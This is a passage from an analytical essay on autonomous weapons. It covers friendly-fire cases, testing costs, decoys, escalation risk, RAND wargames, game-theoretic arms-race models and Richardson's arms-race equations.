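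An army can also lose the benefit of its automation if mistakes make its own side stop trusting it. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask, so in Hawley's judgement the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight.

One objection to using these cases as evidence for diminishing returns is that the Tornado was destroyed with a human in the loop, so removing the human cannot have caused it. Hawley answers that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. An Army investigation also criticized the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". Scharre adds that people stopped the system after each failure, while a Patriot that nobody could halt might have shot down many more aircraft.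 That is plausible, but we cannot tell from two incidents how many more.

One of Hawley's ideas suggests that the gains might not shrink at high levels of autonomy. Hawley describes a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and reliable automation, where machines are not reliable enough to be left alone, but people are bad at watching them for hours and then taking over in a moment of panic. If the danger is greatest in the middle of the scale, a state with truly reliable software might gain a lot by moving to higher autonomy.

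People also shoot their own side when they use little automation. CNA (2018), an American research organization, reports that friendly fire caused 17% of US casualties in major combat operations in Iraq in 2003. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that in December 2024 a US Navy ship mistook an American Super Hornet for a Houthi missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected safely.

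CNA concludes that requiring a person to approve each shot will not eliminate the risk to civilians. The international force in Afghanistan had more success from 2009 by moving some of the critical decisions into the planning stage, before anyone was under pressure. If planners catch most of the wrong targets in advance, the person approving each shot has fewer left to catch, and removing that approval does less damage.

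### Wider discretion is harder to test

A missile that homes in on one chosen radar needs testing against radars, but a weapon that chooses among everything in a valley needs testing against any combination of things it might meet there. With 10 kinds of target, 5 kinds of weather, 5 types of terrain and 10 enemy tricks, testers have 2,500 combinations to consider. Adding 4 possible arrangements of civilians and friendly troops raises that to 10,000.

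Stricter reliability requirements have a similar effect. To be 95% confident that a weapon picks a wrong target less than once in 100 engagements, testers need about 300 independent trials without a mistake. If the limit is once in 10,000, they need about 30,000. At $500 a trial, roughly what one drone sortie in Ukraine costs in materiel, the bill rises from $150,000 to $15 million. A substantial change to the software could require repeating the trials. Simulated trials are much cheaper, but testers then have to show that the simulation resembles real combat. Armed forces do not seem to publish what they spend on such tests, so the actual cost is unknown.

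Testing can also miss problems that look obvious afterwards. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, their computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, a problem that testing had not revealed. Scharre cites estimates that very rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even this standard would leave between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. Most would be harmless, but it is hard to know in advance which are not.

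Horowitz and Kahn doubt that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would add value on board a weapon, although a model with broader knowledge might cope better with situations that nobody tested. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz says Anthropic is "probably correct" about the limits of these models in powering autonomous weapons, and gives those limits as a reason the Pentagon is not using them this way. A small munition that has a few seconds to tell a tank from a tractor has little use for fluent language, and a model that can respond in more ways gives testers more to check. This is expert judgement, not a trial result, and it applies to language models on the weapon itself, so the same models could still be useful at headquarters.

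### Decoys and deception

A new weapon gives opponents a reason to study it. They can break into its software, feed it false data (spoofing), or exploit its predictable behaviour. For example, an army that knows its enemy has radar-hunting munitions could leave cheap transmitters in empty fields as decoys.

Suppose there are 10 real radars and 40 decoys in an area, and the munitions cannot tell them apart. On average, 20 of every 100 munitions will attack a real radar. If an intelligence officer can rule out 30 of the decoys, perhaps because aerial photographs show no crews or generators beside them, 50 of every 100 will. Letting the munitions select their own targets would then mean 30 fewer attacks on real radars per 100 munitions. The officer's advantage comes from information that the munitions lack, so it would disappear if the munitions received the same photographs and could interpret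 them equally well.

Scharre describes a 2015 study of neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. Shown images that looked to people like static or wavy lines, the networks identified them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. A soldier would not have made that mistake. But soldiers do mistake inflatable tanks for real ones, and software with an infrared camera might detect that an inflatable tank has no warm engine. The study shows that machines can make strange errors, but it doesn't show that they are easier to fool than people overall. The most useful figure would be how often decoys fool weapons that choose their own targets, but neither side in Ukraine seems to have published it.

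Deception probably affects the highest levels of autonomy most when an army sends out many copies of the same weapon, since a trick that works on one should work on all of them. The owner can correct the software, but may waste several attacks before noticing the problem, and this could take longer with nobody watching through the weapons' cameras.

### Losing control of escalation

Commanders usually want to be able to limit a fight as well as win it. CNAS (2021) reports that Chinese scholars have imagined combat moving too fast for people to follow, which they call a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call "hyperwar". Commanders might hand control to machines under competitive pressure and then be unable to manage escalation or end the war.

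Altmann and Sauer (2017) give the fullest version of this argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. They argue that a weapon acting without a control link has a tactical advantage because it is faster than a remotely controlled opponent. In a crisis, rival swarms might be close enough to destroy each other within seconds, so each side's software would have to treat a possible attack as real almost at once or risk losing its swarm. A sudden manoeuvre, or a flash of sunlight that looked like a rocket flame, could then start an exchange of fire. Neither side could test for this beforehand, because neither would give the other its software.

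They cite markets as evidence that competing programs can drive each other to absurd results. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other and raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated trading contributed to a fall of nearly 10% in the Dow Jones index within minutes. Stock exchanges can halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, but no authority could halt fighting between two armies in this way.

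Their other comparison is with false alarms of nuclear attack during the Cold War, when people had time to check. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. Ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, which left time to question a warning, but swarms at close range might leave no time to do so.

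Deliberate attacks could also become more tempting. Altmann and Sauer expect swarms to be cheap and very hard to defend against, and to put fewer of the attacker's soldiers at risk, which would reward whoever struck first. They call this crisis instability, meaning that the weapons themselves give states reasons to escalate in a crisis.

Altmann and Sauer's case is well reasoned but has no military data behind it. Both belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sharkey chairs, and favoured a ban. Their market examples are real, but pricing programs are not much like weapons, and somebody corrected the textbook's price before anyone bought it. A government could also program its swarms to retreat after an ambiguous signal, though it might hesitate if it expected the other side to shoot. By their own account, the mechanism requires both sides to have autonomous weapons,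 so a state fighting a weaker opponent that lacks them might see no reduction in its gains.

### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes a wargame set in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had large numbers of autonomous systems. In this simulated conflict, people played the governments and armed forces, and could choose different levels of autonomy for their systems.

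The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan published an account of the moves. The United States and Japan held naval exercises with their ships' missile defences on fully autonomous settings, and China only watched. China's AI then ordered one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, and the American players could not understand why. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship.

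Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China then launched a large missile attack on their fleets, which withdrew after some losses. China declared victory and the game ended, although the American side said it would have considered striking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

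RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In the Sasakawa account, however, the main turning points were fairly slow. The players misread the small, unusual blockade, and destroying unmanned ships and aircraft seemed less serious than killing people. The second problem can arise without autonomy, because remotely piloted aircraft have no crew on board either.

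RAND also concluded that escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting. The United States and Japan mostly followed this pattern, while China left more decisions to AI and had more people in danger. In this game, leaving decisions to machines was dangerous, but it also let China choose when to escalate, while the more cautious side kept having to react. The game is therefore not clear evidence that military gains shrink at high levels of autonomy.

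The study was exploratory, and another set of players might have behaved differently. A single game also cannot show what would have happened if people had made all of China's decisions. Larger experiments are feasible. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) put 107 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China and compared their choices with those of language models. A trial of that size in which only the weapons' level of autonomy varied would provide much more evidence about escalation than RAND's game does.

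### Where the last step may bring the most

Jamming is the clearest exception to diminishing returns. If a drone needs approval and its link fails, the quality of the officer's judgement no longer matters. Suppose a drone destroys the right target on 80% of missions when an officer can approve the attack, and on 60% when it chooses for itself. If jamming cuts the link on a share *j* of missions, the marginal gain from removing approval is

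60% − 80% × (1 − *j*)

With no jamming, the step makes the drone worse by 20 percentage points. At *j* = 25% it makes no difference, and at *j* = 90% it adds 52 points. The step can therefore be anything from a mistake to the biggest improvement available, depending on how much jamming there is over a front line. Russia may already have taken this step with the V2U, a munition that can reportedly select and engage targets without a radio link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

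Scharre is less convinced that attackers need this step. Jam-resistant radios can carry small amounts of data over short distances, so a person in a nearby vehicle could still approve targets. If such a radio worked on half of the jammed missions, the 52-point gain would shrink to 16. Designers can also choose what a weapon does when its link fails. It might attack only targets that people have already approved, or also shoot back in self-defence, or search for new targets. Allowing self-defence would protect an expensive drone without letting it start attacks. Much of this argument depends on whether the radios work as well in war as in theory, and Scharre wrote before the heavy jamming in Ukraine.

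A different RAND experiment gives autonomy some support. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game about a battle between American and Russian companies (units of perhaps a hundred soldiers). The remotely operated vehicles had weaknesses that the enemy could easily exploit, and they did worse than both fully autonomous and crewed vehicles. Players often used the robotic vehicles as bait.

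However, the players completed only two games, and only one included the new technology. Tarraf and colleagues wrote jamming into the rules, so the result partly reflects how severe they made it. They also compared remote control with full autonomy, which are far apart on the scale. Terminal guidance might have provided much of the benefit without full autonomy.

A swarm can run into a different limit when one officer has to approve every attack. If 100 drones reach an enemy camp together and the vehicles there will scatter in two minutes, an officer who needs 30 seconds per target can approve 4 attacks, and one who needs 3 seconds can approve 40. Without approval, all 100 drones can attack. Cutting approval time to 3 seconds therefore adds 36 attacks, and removing approval adds another 60. The last 3 seconds hardly mattered in the earlier attack by a single drone, but here they add up because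 the officer spends them on every target.

The army could also get all 100 attacks by having three officers who take 3 seconds each. The last step would then save only those three officers, a much smaller gain. If each target deserved 30 seconds of thought, the army would need 25 officers, and removing them would save much more. The gain looks larger the more human judgement the army wants to preserve.

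Speed matters even more in missile defence, where a large number of officers might still be too slow. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts that defending against a large salvo of ballistic missiles requires a high level of automation. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier US system built to defend against a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Hawley thinks the mode was entirely appropriate for that job. The trouble began when the Army used similar logic at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft were flying.

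### Jumps and S-shaped curves

With diminishing returns, military gains would rise steeply at first and then level off as autonomy increases. The examples of jamming and swarms suggest that the gains could follow other patterns.

In some cases, the gains would shrink and then grow again. In a simplified example, an army plans 100 drone attacks, and nothing can go wrong except the radio link. The link holds throughout 50 attacks, fails during the final dive in 30, and fails before the drone has found a target in 20. With remote control, 50 attacks succeed. Terminal guidance raises this to 80. Quicker approvals then add nothing, because the remaining 20 drones have no link to receive them. Letting the drones choose their own targets raises the total to 100. The three steps add 30, 0 and 20 successful attacks, so an army that stopped after the second step because it had gained nothing would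 miss the last 20.

The enemy can change these numbers. If it responded to terminal guidance by placing jammers further forward, more links would fail early, and the last step would be worth more than 20. Jamming increases the gain from letting a weapon choose its own target, but decoys reduce it.

An S-shaped curve rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. It can occur when a weapon has to complete several tasks in a row without help. Suppose a drone beyond radio range must navigate, find a target, identify it and hit it. If it completes each task with probability *p*, independently of the others, it succeeds with probability *p*⁴. If an army sends five drones and needs only one to succeed, its chance of success is 1 − (1 − *p*⁴)⁵.

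| Reliability of each function | One drone succeeds | At least one of five succeeds | Marginal gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.05% | |
| 30% | 0.8% | 4% | 4 |
| 50% | 6% | 28% | 24 |
| 70% | 24% | 75% | 47 |
| 90% | 66% | 99.5% | 25 |

The early improvements achieve almost nothing because the mission needs all four functions, and when they are weak, at least one nearly always fails. The gains are largest in the middle and fall once the mission is close to certain to succeed. Each horizontal step is an equal increase in reliability, so renumbering the levels of autonomy could not change the shape of the curve, though changing other assumptions could. If the five drones shared a software fault, they might all fail together, and sending five would help much less. For a single drone, the gains keep growing throughout the table.

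An army at 30% reliability would see little return on its investment and might conclude that autonomy was overrated. At 50%, it would be about to make its largest gain. Small gains so far are therefore weak evidence that the next ones will be small. No armed force seems to have published measured gains for a single weapon at every step, so outsiders can't tell which of these shapes is typical.

### Does better AI move the point where gains flatten?

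AI has improved enormously since Scharre and Hawley wrote, so their evidence about machines is more outdated than it seems, particularly the study in which neural networks classified static as animals. Their evidence about people remains useful because operators in 2026 get bored and panic much as they did in 2003.

Better recognition software should reduce the number of wrong attacks added by removing the officer. In the example with 1,000 proposed targets, suppose the software made 1 mistake instead of 10 and the officer still caught four-fifths of mistakes. Removing the officer would then add about 1 wrong attack instead of 8, while still allowing 33 extra attacks. Faster software would also shorten the other parts of an attack, so the approval would take up a larger share of the total time. With either change, the gains would flatten at a higher level of autonomy.

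Chess provides a partial precedent. After Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, teams of people and programs played better than either alone. According to Scharre, by 2016 the person added nothing in very fast games and might do harm, and he expected the same of slower games as computers improved. A battlefield is much messier than a chessboard, and an enemy can break the rules, but human approval could also lose its value first in the attacks that leave the least time to think, and later in slower ones.

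Progress helps less with the other problems. A drone still takes time to fly to its target. The enemy can use better AI to design better decoys, and no model can be tested against software that a rival keeps secret. Testing may get cheaper as simulations improve, but a state that wants to use its weapons in more varied situations will need more of it. Escalation could even become harder to control if both sides' weapons react faster.

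According to CSIS, the American government's new yearly review of Directive 3000.09 is meant to keep pace with AI. An estimate of the level of autonomy at which the gains flatten would also need yearly review, since one based on last year's software could already be too low.

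## How does one state's autonomy change what its rivals want to build?

A government choosing how autonomous to make its weapons has to weigh the gains from each level against the cost, and those gains may flatten near the top of the scale. It may also have to consider what its rivals have. A state's best response is the level that serves it best, given its rival's level. If each state's best response rises when its rival's level rises, the two can push each other up the scale. Otherwise, both may still choose higher levels, each for its own reasons.

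### A race with four levels

Suppose two hostile states, A and B, can each build weapons at autonomy level 0, 1, 2 or 3. In this invented example, level 1 gives its owner a total military advantage of 6, level 2 gives 9 and level 3 gives 10, and the rival loses the same amount. Each level costs its owner 2. It also exposes the rival to accidents, such as a drone crossing the border and attacking by mistake, a risk that lowers the rival's payoff by 1.5 per level. The table shows A's payoff in each case, with its best result in each column in bold.

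| | B at level 0 | B at level 1 | B at level 2 | B at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at level 0 | 0 | −7.5 | −12 | −14.5 |
| A at level 1 | 4 | −3.5 | −8 | −10.5 |
| A at level 2 | **5** | **−2.5** | **−7** | **−9.5** |
| A at level 3 | 4 | −3.5 | −8 | −10.5 |

Level 2 is A's best choice in every column, and B faces the same table, so both choose level 2. Each ends at −7, although each would have had 0 if neither had moved. Their advantages of 9 cancel out, so each loses 4 for its own weapons and 3 for the danger from its rival's.

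This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by arming no matter what the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had armed. Arjun Uppal applies the same idea to India and China in a 2026 monograph for the Centre for Land Warfare Studies in New Delhi. Uppal assumes a single model of autonomy instead of levels, so the analysis does not address how far up a scale the two countries would go.

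Diminishing returns shorten the race in the example but do not prevent it. The three steps bring gains of 6, 3 and 1, and the last is not worth its cost of 2. If every step had brought 6, both states would have gone to level 3 and ended at −10.5. For no race to occur, the first step would have to bring a gain of less than 2. Cheaper software would lengthen the race, because at a cost of 0.5 per level even the last step would be worth taking.

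The accident risk does not affect either state's choice, because it falls on the other state. If each state bore the losses from accidents its own weapons caused, each level would lower its payoff by 3.5 instead of 2. Both would then stop at level 1, each with a payoff of −3.5.

B's level greatly affects how well A does, but A should choose level 2 whatever B does, even if B stays at 0. With a perfect measurement of B's weapons, A would know how worried to be but would make the same choice. Neither state is responding to the other's level when both climb from 0 to 2, though an observer would probably call it an arms race.

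It would be much more useful for A to know how much advantage each level gives. If A's generals thought level 3 gave an advantage of 12 when it really gave 10, they would build it and end up worse off. Such mistakes are likely with new technology. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes early "hype periods", when people overestimate how well a technology works, and later "trust gaps", when they underestimate it.

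### When falling behind is what hurts

Now suppose neither government wants to attack, but both fear being attacked. A lead is worth nothing to them, but a state loses 6 if it is one level behind, 9 if it is two behind, and 10 if it is three behind. The costs and accident risks are the same as before.

| | B at level 0 | B at level 1 | B at level 2 | B at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at level 0 | **0** | −7.5 | −12 | −14.5 |
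| A at level 1 | −2 | **−3.5** | −11 | −15.5 |
| A at level 2 | −4 | −5.5 | **−7** | −14.5 |
| A at level 3 | −6 | −7.5 | −9 | **−10.5** |

A's best response is now to match B. Neither state can gain by moving away from a tie alone, so restraint by both at level 0 is stable, but so is a tie at any other level. Two states at level 3 would each lose by being the only one to come down, even though both would prefer to be at 0. The two governments could therefore end up with payoffs of 0 or −10.5, depending on what they expect of each other. Restraint would also survive a small reward for leading, as long as the drawbacks of taking the lead outweighed it.

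In 2016 the US deputy secretary of defense, Bob Work, said the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only where events move faster than human reactions. But Altmann and Sauer quote Work as adding that it might face "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines", and would then have to decide how to compete. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* reports a similar worry from Horowitz, that fighting at machine speed can win a war faster but can also lose one faster, and that fear of a quick defeat could lead nuclear-armed states to automate.

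In this version of the game, knowing the rival's level matters a great deal. Suppose A knows that B is at either level 0 or level 2, and puts the chance of level 2 at *q*. A's expected payoff is −12*q* if it stays at level 0 and −4 − 3*q* if it builds to level 2. (Levels 1 and 3 are never better than both of these.) The two payoffs are equal when *q* is 4/9, or about 44%. A should therefore arm whenever *q* is above 4/9, even if it thinks B has probably stayed at level 0. B will reason the same way about A.

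Since restraint is so hard to prove, B may be unable to get A's estimate below 44%, even if B is telling the truth.

A can lose by misjudging B's level in either direction. If B is at level 2 and A believes it is at 0, A stays at 0 and ends at −12 instead of −7, a loss of 5. If B is at 0 and A believes it is at 2, A spends 4 on weapons it did not need. B will then see A's new weapons and match them, which brings both states to −7 and raises A's loss from 4 to 7. A cautious government might prefer to overestimate if it compared only the losses before B's reply, 4 against 5.

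Real rivalries probably mix the two games, and a state's best response can also depend on things that no autonomy scale measures. Russia's jammers, for example, have given Ukraine a strong reason to put guidance software on its drones, whatever the autonomy level of Russia's own drones. A state trying to predict what its rival will build should probably consider its own jammers as well as its own autonomous weapons.

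### Does autonomy favour attack or defence?

In the four-level race, one state's gain was always the other's loss. But an interceptor that protects a power station may threaten nobody. If the whole advantage were protective, A and B would still both build to level 2, but each would gain 9, pay 4 and bear an accident risk of 3, ending at +2. The build-up leaves both worse off than at the start only if more than two-ninths of each state's advantage comes at the other's expense. It therefore matters a good deal whether autonomy mainly helps attackers or defenders.

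Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* gives arguments that autonomy favours attackers and arguments that it favours defenders. Most autonomous weapons so far have been defensive, though radar-hunting munitions exist mainly to break through air defences. Swarms of cheap drones could overwhelm defences, but better software could also improve those defences. Kallenborn thinks the unreliability of autonomous weapons may favour defenders, who know the ground and can arrange it to confuse an attacker's machines. Defensive weapons may also be cheaper because many do not have to move. But wars that risk fewer soldiers may be easier to start, which helps attackers.

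Kallenborn's example of unreliability is the Uran-9, a Russian combat vehicle that a human crew drove by remote control, so its failure in Syria is weak evidence about autonomy. It struggled there to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away and couldn't use its sensors or weapons while moving. The argument about price is also doubtful for small drones, since attackers in Ukraine have used very cheap ones.

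Kallenborn concludes that the balance between offence and defence depends on which applications turn out to matter most. This seems right, and it makes a rival's purchases harder to interpret. The same active protection system can guard a vehicle on its own side of the border or in an invading column. Altmann and Sauer point out that some automatic defences already fire back at the source of an attack, which makes defence even harder to distinguish from offence. A neighbour that cannot tell whether a system is meant for defence or invasion has a reason to prepare for invasion.

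A rival may also respond with a different kind of weapon. Many theorists consider nuclear weapons defensive because they let a state retaliate after any attack. Kallenborn describes the idea that networks of sensors and unmanned vessels could one day find every nuclear submarine in the ocean, though managing such a network and hitting every target would be very difficult. A state that feared this might automate its missile warning system so that it could launch before losing its submarines, rather than build undersea drones of its own.

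Horowitz argues that how nuclear powers use AI will depend mainly on how confident they are that their forces could survive a first strike and retaliate. The more confident they are, the less likely they are to take dangerous risks with AI. Horowitz acknowledges that there is almost no evidence yet. If the argument is correct, the autonomy of one state's weapons will matter most to its rivals when it threatens their ability to retaliate.

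### Deploying weapons before they are safe

A and B could only decide how far up the scale to go. Real governments also decide whether to use a new weapon now or wait until they understand it better. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), presents a formal model of that decision. It covers many military uses of AI, from drones to cyberweapons, and its levels measure technical knowledge instead of autonomy.

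In one model, two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's level. Each period, a state either waits or deploys a version of the technology, up to the most powerful one it knows how to build. More powerful versions are more likely to win a decisive advantage but also to cause a disaster for both sides, such as an accidental war. States that wait may learn more, and at level 3 the technology is perfectly safe. The winner scores 0 and the loser −*e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. A disaster gives both −1. Since *e* is below 1, both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

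One result is that a state that is slightly behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. If enmity is high and the laggard's cruder technology works fairly well, the laggard takes the risk of using it. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and the total risk falls. If enmity is only moderate or the laggard is weak, it waits, and the total risk rises when it catches up. An air force with mediocre recognition software might behave like the first kind of laggard if it removed human approval so that its drones' speed would make up for their inaccuracy.

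The other main result is that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In the paper's low-enmity example, one state has reached level 2 and the other is at level 1. If deploying the most powerful available version carries a 21% risk of disaster, both states wait, and under the model's rules the total chance of disaster is about 4%. If researchers reduce that risk to 16%, both states deploy immediately and the total rises to about 17%. Further safety improvements then lower the total again, because both states are already deploying immediately.

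Stafford and colleagues write that major powers have avoided fully autonomous robotic weapons partly because they fear terrible mistakes, so somewhat safer versions could persuade governments to field them while substantial risks remain. But they think safety research helps if states would deploy the weapons anyway, which may happen when enmity is high.

In part of the model's range, each state refrains from the riskier versions only if it expects the other to do the same, as in the game where falling behind hurts. But the model assumes that one successful deployment wins the race. That assumption fits the lower steps of autonomy poorly, because terminal guidance in Ukraine has been valuable without deciding the war. It might suit a weapon that could destroy an enemy's forces in a single surprise attack.

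### What states know about each other

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, compared races in which rivals can see each other's capability with races in which they cannot. Each state starts with a capability that it cannot change, then chooses how much safety to buy at the expense of performance. As before, a disaster hurts everyone. The chance of winning depends on the state's lead in performance and on how decisive the race is:

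chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

Here *m* is the decisiveness. With *m* = 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning, so luck matters far more than the lead. With *m* = 20, the same lead gives it an 88% chance, which makes it very tempting to cut corners on safety to get slightly ahead.

When rival states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but drop their precautions to win if they are close. In a simulation with high enmity, making capabilities public made the race safer when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was above.

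If these results carry over to autonomous weapons, openness might help at some levels of autonomy and do harm at others. Better terminal guidance gives an army an advantage that luck, jamming and numbers can easily outweigh. A contest between two swarms that could destroy each other within seconds would be far more decisive, and the states that owned them might take more risks if they knew they were almost equal. Nobody has measured *m* for any of these weapons, so this is only a possibility.

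Emery-Xu and colleagues support the model with historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa was more secretive, assembling a nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without testing them publicly, and no rival raced to match it.

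The paper gives Sputnik, the first satellite, as an example of public information speeding up a close race. Before Sputnik's launch in October 1957, President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority. Afterwards the programme became urgent, and the first American satellite was in orbit four months later.

The missile case fits the model less well than it first seems. The United States knew by 1961 that it was far ahead, yet it had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. If a mistaken estimate had been the main cause of the build-up, correcting it should have slowed construction. Perhaps the programme had become hard to stop, or the government wanted that many missiles whatever the Soviet Union had, as A and B do in the four-level race. The cases were also chosen to illustrate the model, so they are not an independent test of it.

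### Cheaper wars and cheaper threats

A rival's autonomous weapons may matter because they make its government more willing to fight. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, examines this with a game-theoretic model of major powers confronting each other over a third country. It identifies three ways autonomous weapons could make war more likely: by improving a state's prospects of success, reducing the economic costs of war, or increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is guaranteed, and each would give America's competitors only a slightly stronger incentive to use force.

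The dissertation also found that robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russian public support for a military intervention. Moral arguments had more influence. This is some evidence against the common view that people accept wars more readily when machines do the fighting, though it comes from one scenario in one country.

RAND recommends that the United States deter aggression with technology that improves its chances of winning and makes its forces cheaper to mobilize. A rival might see these improvements as a threat and conclude that it needed more autonomous weapons too, which could worsen the security dilemma. The advice would be sensible if rivals regarded the new forces as purely defensive.

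Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats*, ask how these weapons affect threats. They draw on existing bargaining models, in which a state is willing to fight if

*pv* − *c* > 0

where *p* is its chance of winning, *v* is the value of whatever is in dispute, and *c* is the cost of war. Suppose a strong state has an 80% chance of winning an island worth 10 to it, and a war would cost it 9. Since 8 − 9 is negative, its threats are a bluff. If autonomous weapons reduce the cost to 3, the result is 5 and the threat is real. An island worth only 5 now becomes worth fighting for as well, which is why they expect powerful states to start more disputes over minor issues.

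Autonomous weapons should matter much less between equally strong states. If a rival can destroy a state's cities, most of the harm from a war would come from that destruction, so saving soldiers' lives at the front would hardly reduce the total. A government that wants an equally strong opponent to believe its threats would still have to risk something valuable, for example by stationing troops where an attack would kill them. Sterbenz and Trager share the worry that fast autonomous weapons would give an advantage to whoever strikes first, but note that machines might also avoid some human errors in a crisis.

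They do not examine what the weaker state would buy, but their formula suggests it could raise the cost of war again, perhaps with ordinary missiles that can reach the stronger state's cities. If these added 6 to the cost of a war over the first island, the threat would become a bluff again. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear a worse version of this response, in which countries without autonomous weapons turn to terrorism and assassination. One state's autonomy can therefore start a competition in which its rival never makes its own weapons more autonomous.

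The evidence for threats that carry little risk to a state's own forces comes mostly from remotely piloted aircraft. Sterbenz and Trager mention 568 American drone strikes between 2002 and 2015 in which no pilot died, but remote pilots still controlled the aircraft, so the strikes do not show what further autonomy would add. The theory of costly signals is also open to question, because Amy Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers for *Cheap fights, credible threats* and found that such signals were less credible than theorists had assumed.

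These formal studies show how rivals might respond to a new military technology in general. Their results apply to autonomy levels only by analogy, because none of the studies includes a scale of autonomy. A Dutch simulation does include one.

### Would clear levels ease a race?

In 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues called for agreed levels of autonomy and for governments and manufacturers to state how autonomous their weapons are. One reason they gave for agreeing on levels was that clear levels "will help to avoid tensions and arms-race dynamics" between competing nations, but they offered no model or historical case to support this.

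In the four-level race, the claim is false because A and B choose level 2 whatever they know about each other. It can be true where the harm comes from falling behind. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that B is at level 2, A's best choice is to arm. If clearer information lowers that estimate to 20%, A does best to stay at level 0, and both states avoid the race.

The same clarity can also start an arms race. If B announces that its weapons have reached level 2, A's best response is to build to level 2 as well, so the published level becomes a target. This can happen even if B's announcement is false. Suppose both states are at level 1, and B claims to be at level 2 to impress its neighbours. A builds to level 2, and B then has to do the same. Both end at −7 instead of −3.5. Khrushchev's boast about missiles had a similar result.

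China has argued that autonomous weapons might avoid indiscriminate killing better than people do. Uppal thinks this claim could compel adversaries such as India to match China's capabilities. This is a prediction, not an observed effect, but it suggests that even a reassuring statement about autonomous weapons can push a rival to build them.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues wanted governments to decide where to draw the line before anyone built weapons that crossed it, since going back to lower levels is much harder. This fits the game where falling behind hurts, in which neither state wants to lower its level first. But the 2024 paper reported that weapons had already crossed its preferred line by attacking without direct human involvement. A year later, Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote that the deployment of military AI had outpaced the rules. Clear levels would therefore arrive while states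 were already increasing autonomy, and some states would use the levels to find out how far behind they were.

The effect of publishing autonomy levels on rivals would depend on what the levels describe. A government that announces a high level on the US Air Force's scale is advertising its technical capability. On a scale of human control, it could announce that an officer approves every attack, which might reassure a rival that believed it. But a government can prove a new capability with a public demonstration and has no similar way to prove restraint. Unless that changes, publishing levels is likely to give rivals better evidence of what they need to match than of what they can safely choose not to build.

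## What happens when two rivals race for autonomy in a simulation?

A simulation from the Dutch research institute TNO follows two rival states for thirty years as each adjusts its plans to what the other has built, and tests what happens if they agree to cap autonomy. It derives from a pair of equations by Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who began working on the mathematics of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War.

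### Richardson's equations

Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the equations as

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are how fast those levels change. The first country adds arms in response to its rival's (*ky*), but the burden of its existing arms, which Richardson called fatigue, slows it down (−*ax*). The constant *g* stands for grievances, which make the country arm even if its rival has no arms. The second equation does the same for the other country.

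If both countries have a reaction of 0.3, a fatigue of 0.5 and a grievance of 10, they arm until each has 50 units and then stop, because 0.3 × 50 − 0.5 × 50 + 10 = 0. If the reaction is 0.6 instead, each country is still adding 15 units a year when it reaches 50, and the build-up never ends. In general, arms levels stabilise if *ab* > *kl*, that is, if fatigue outweighs mutual fear.

Richardson described the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Unlike a game-theoretic model, they don't account for whether a country thinks more arms are worth the cost.

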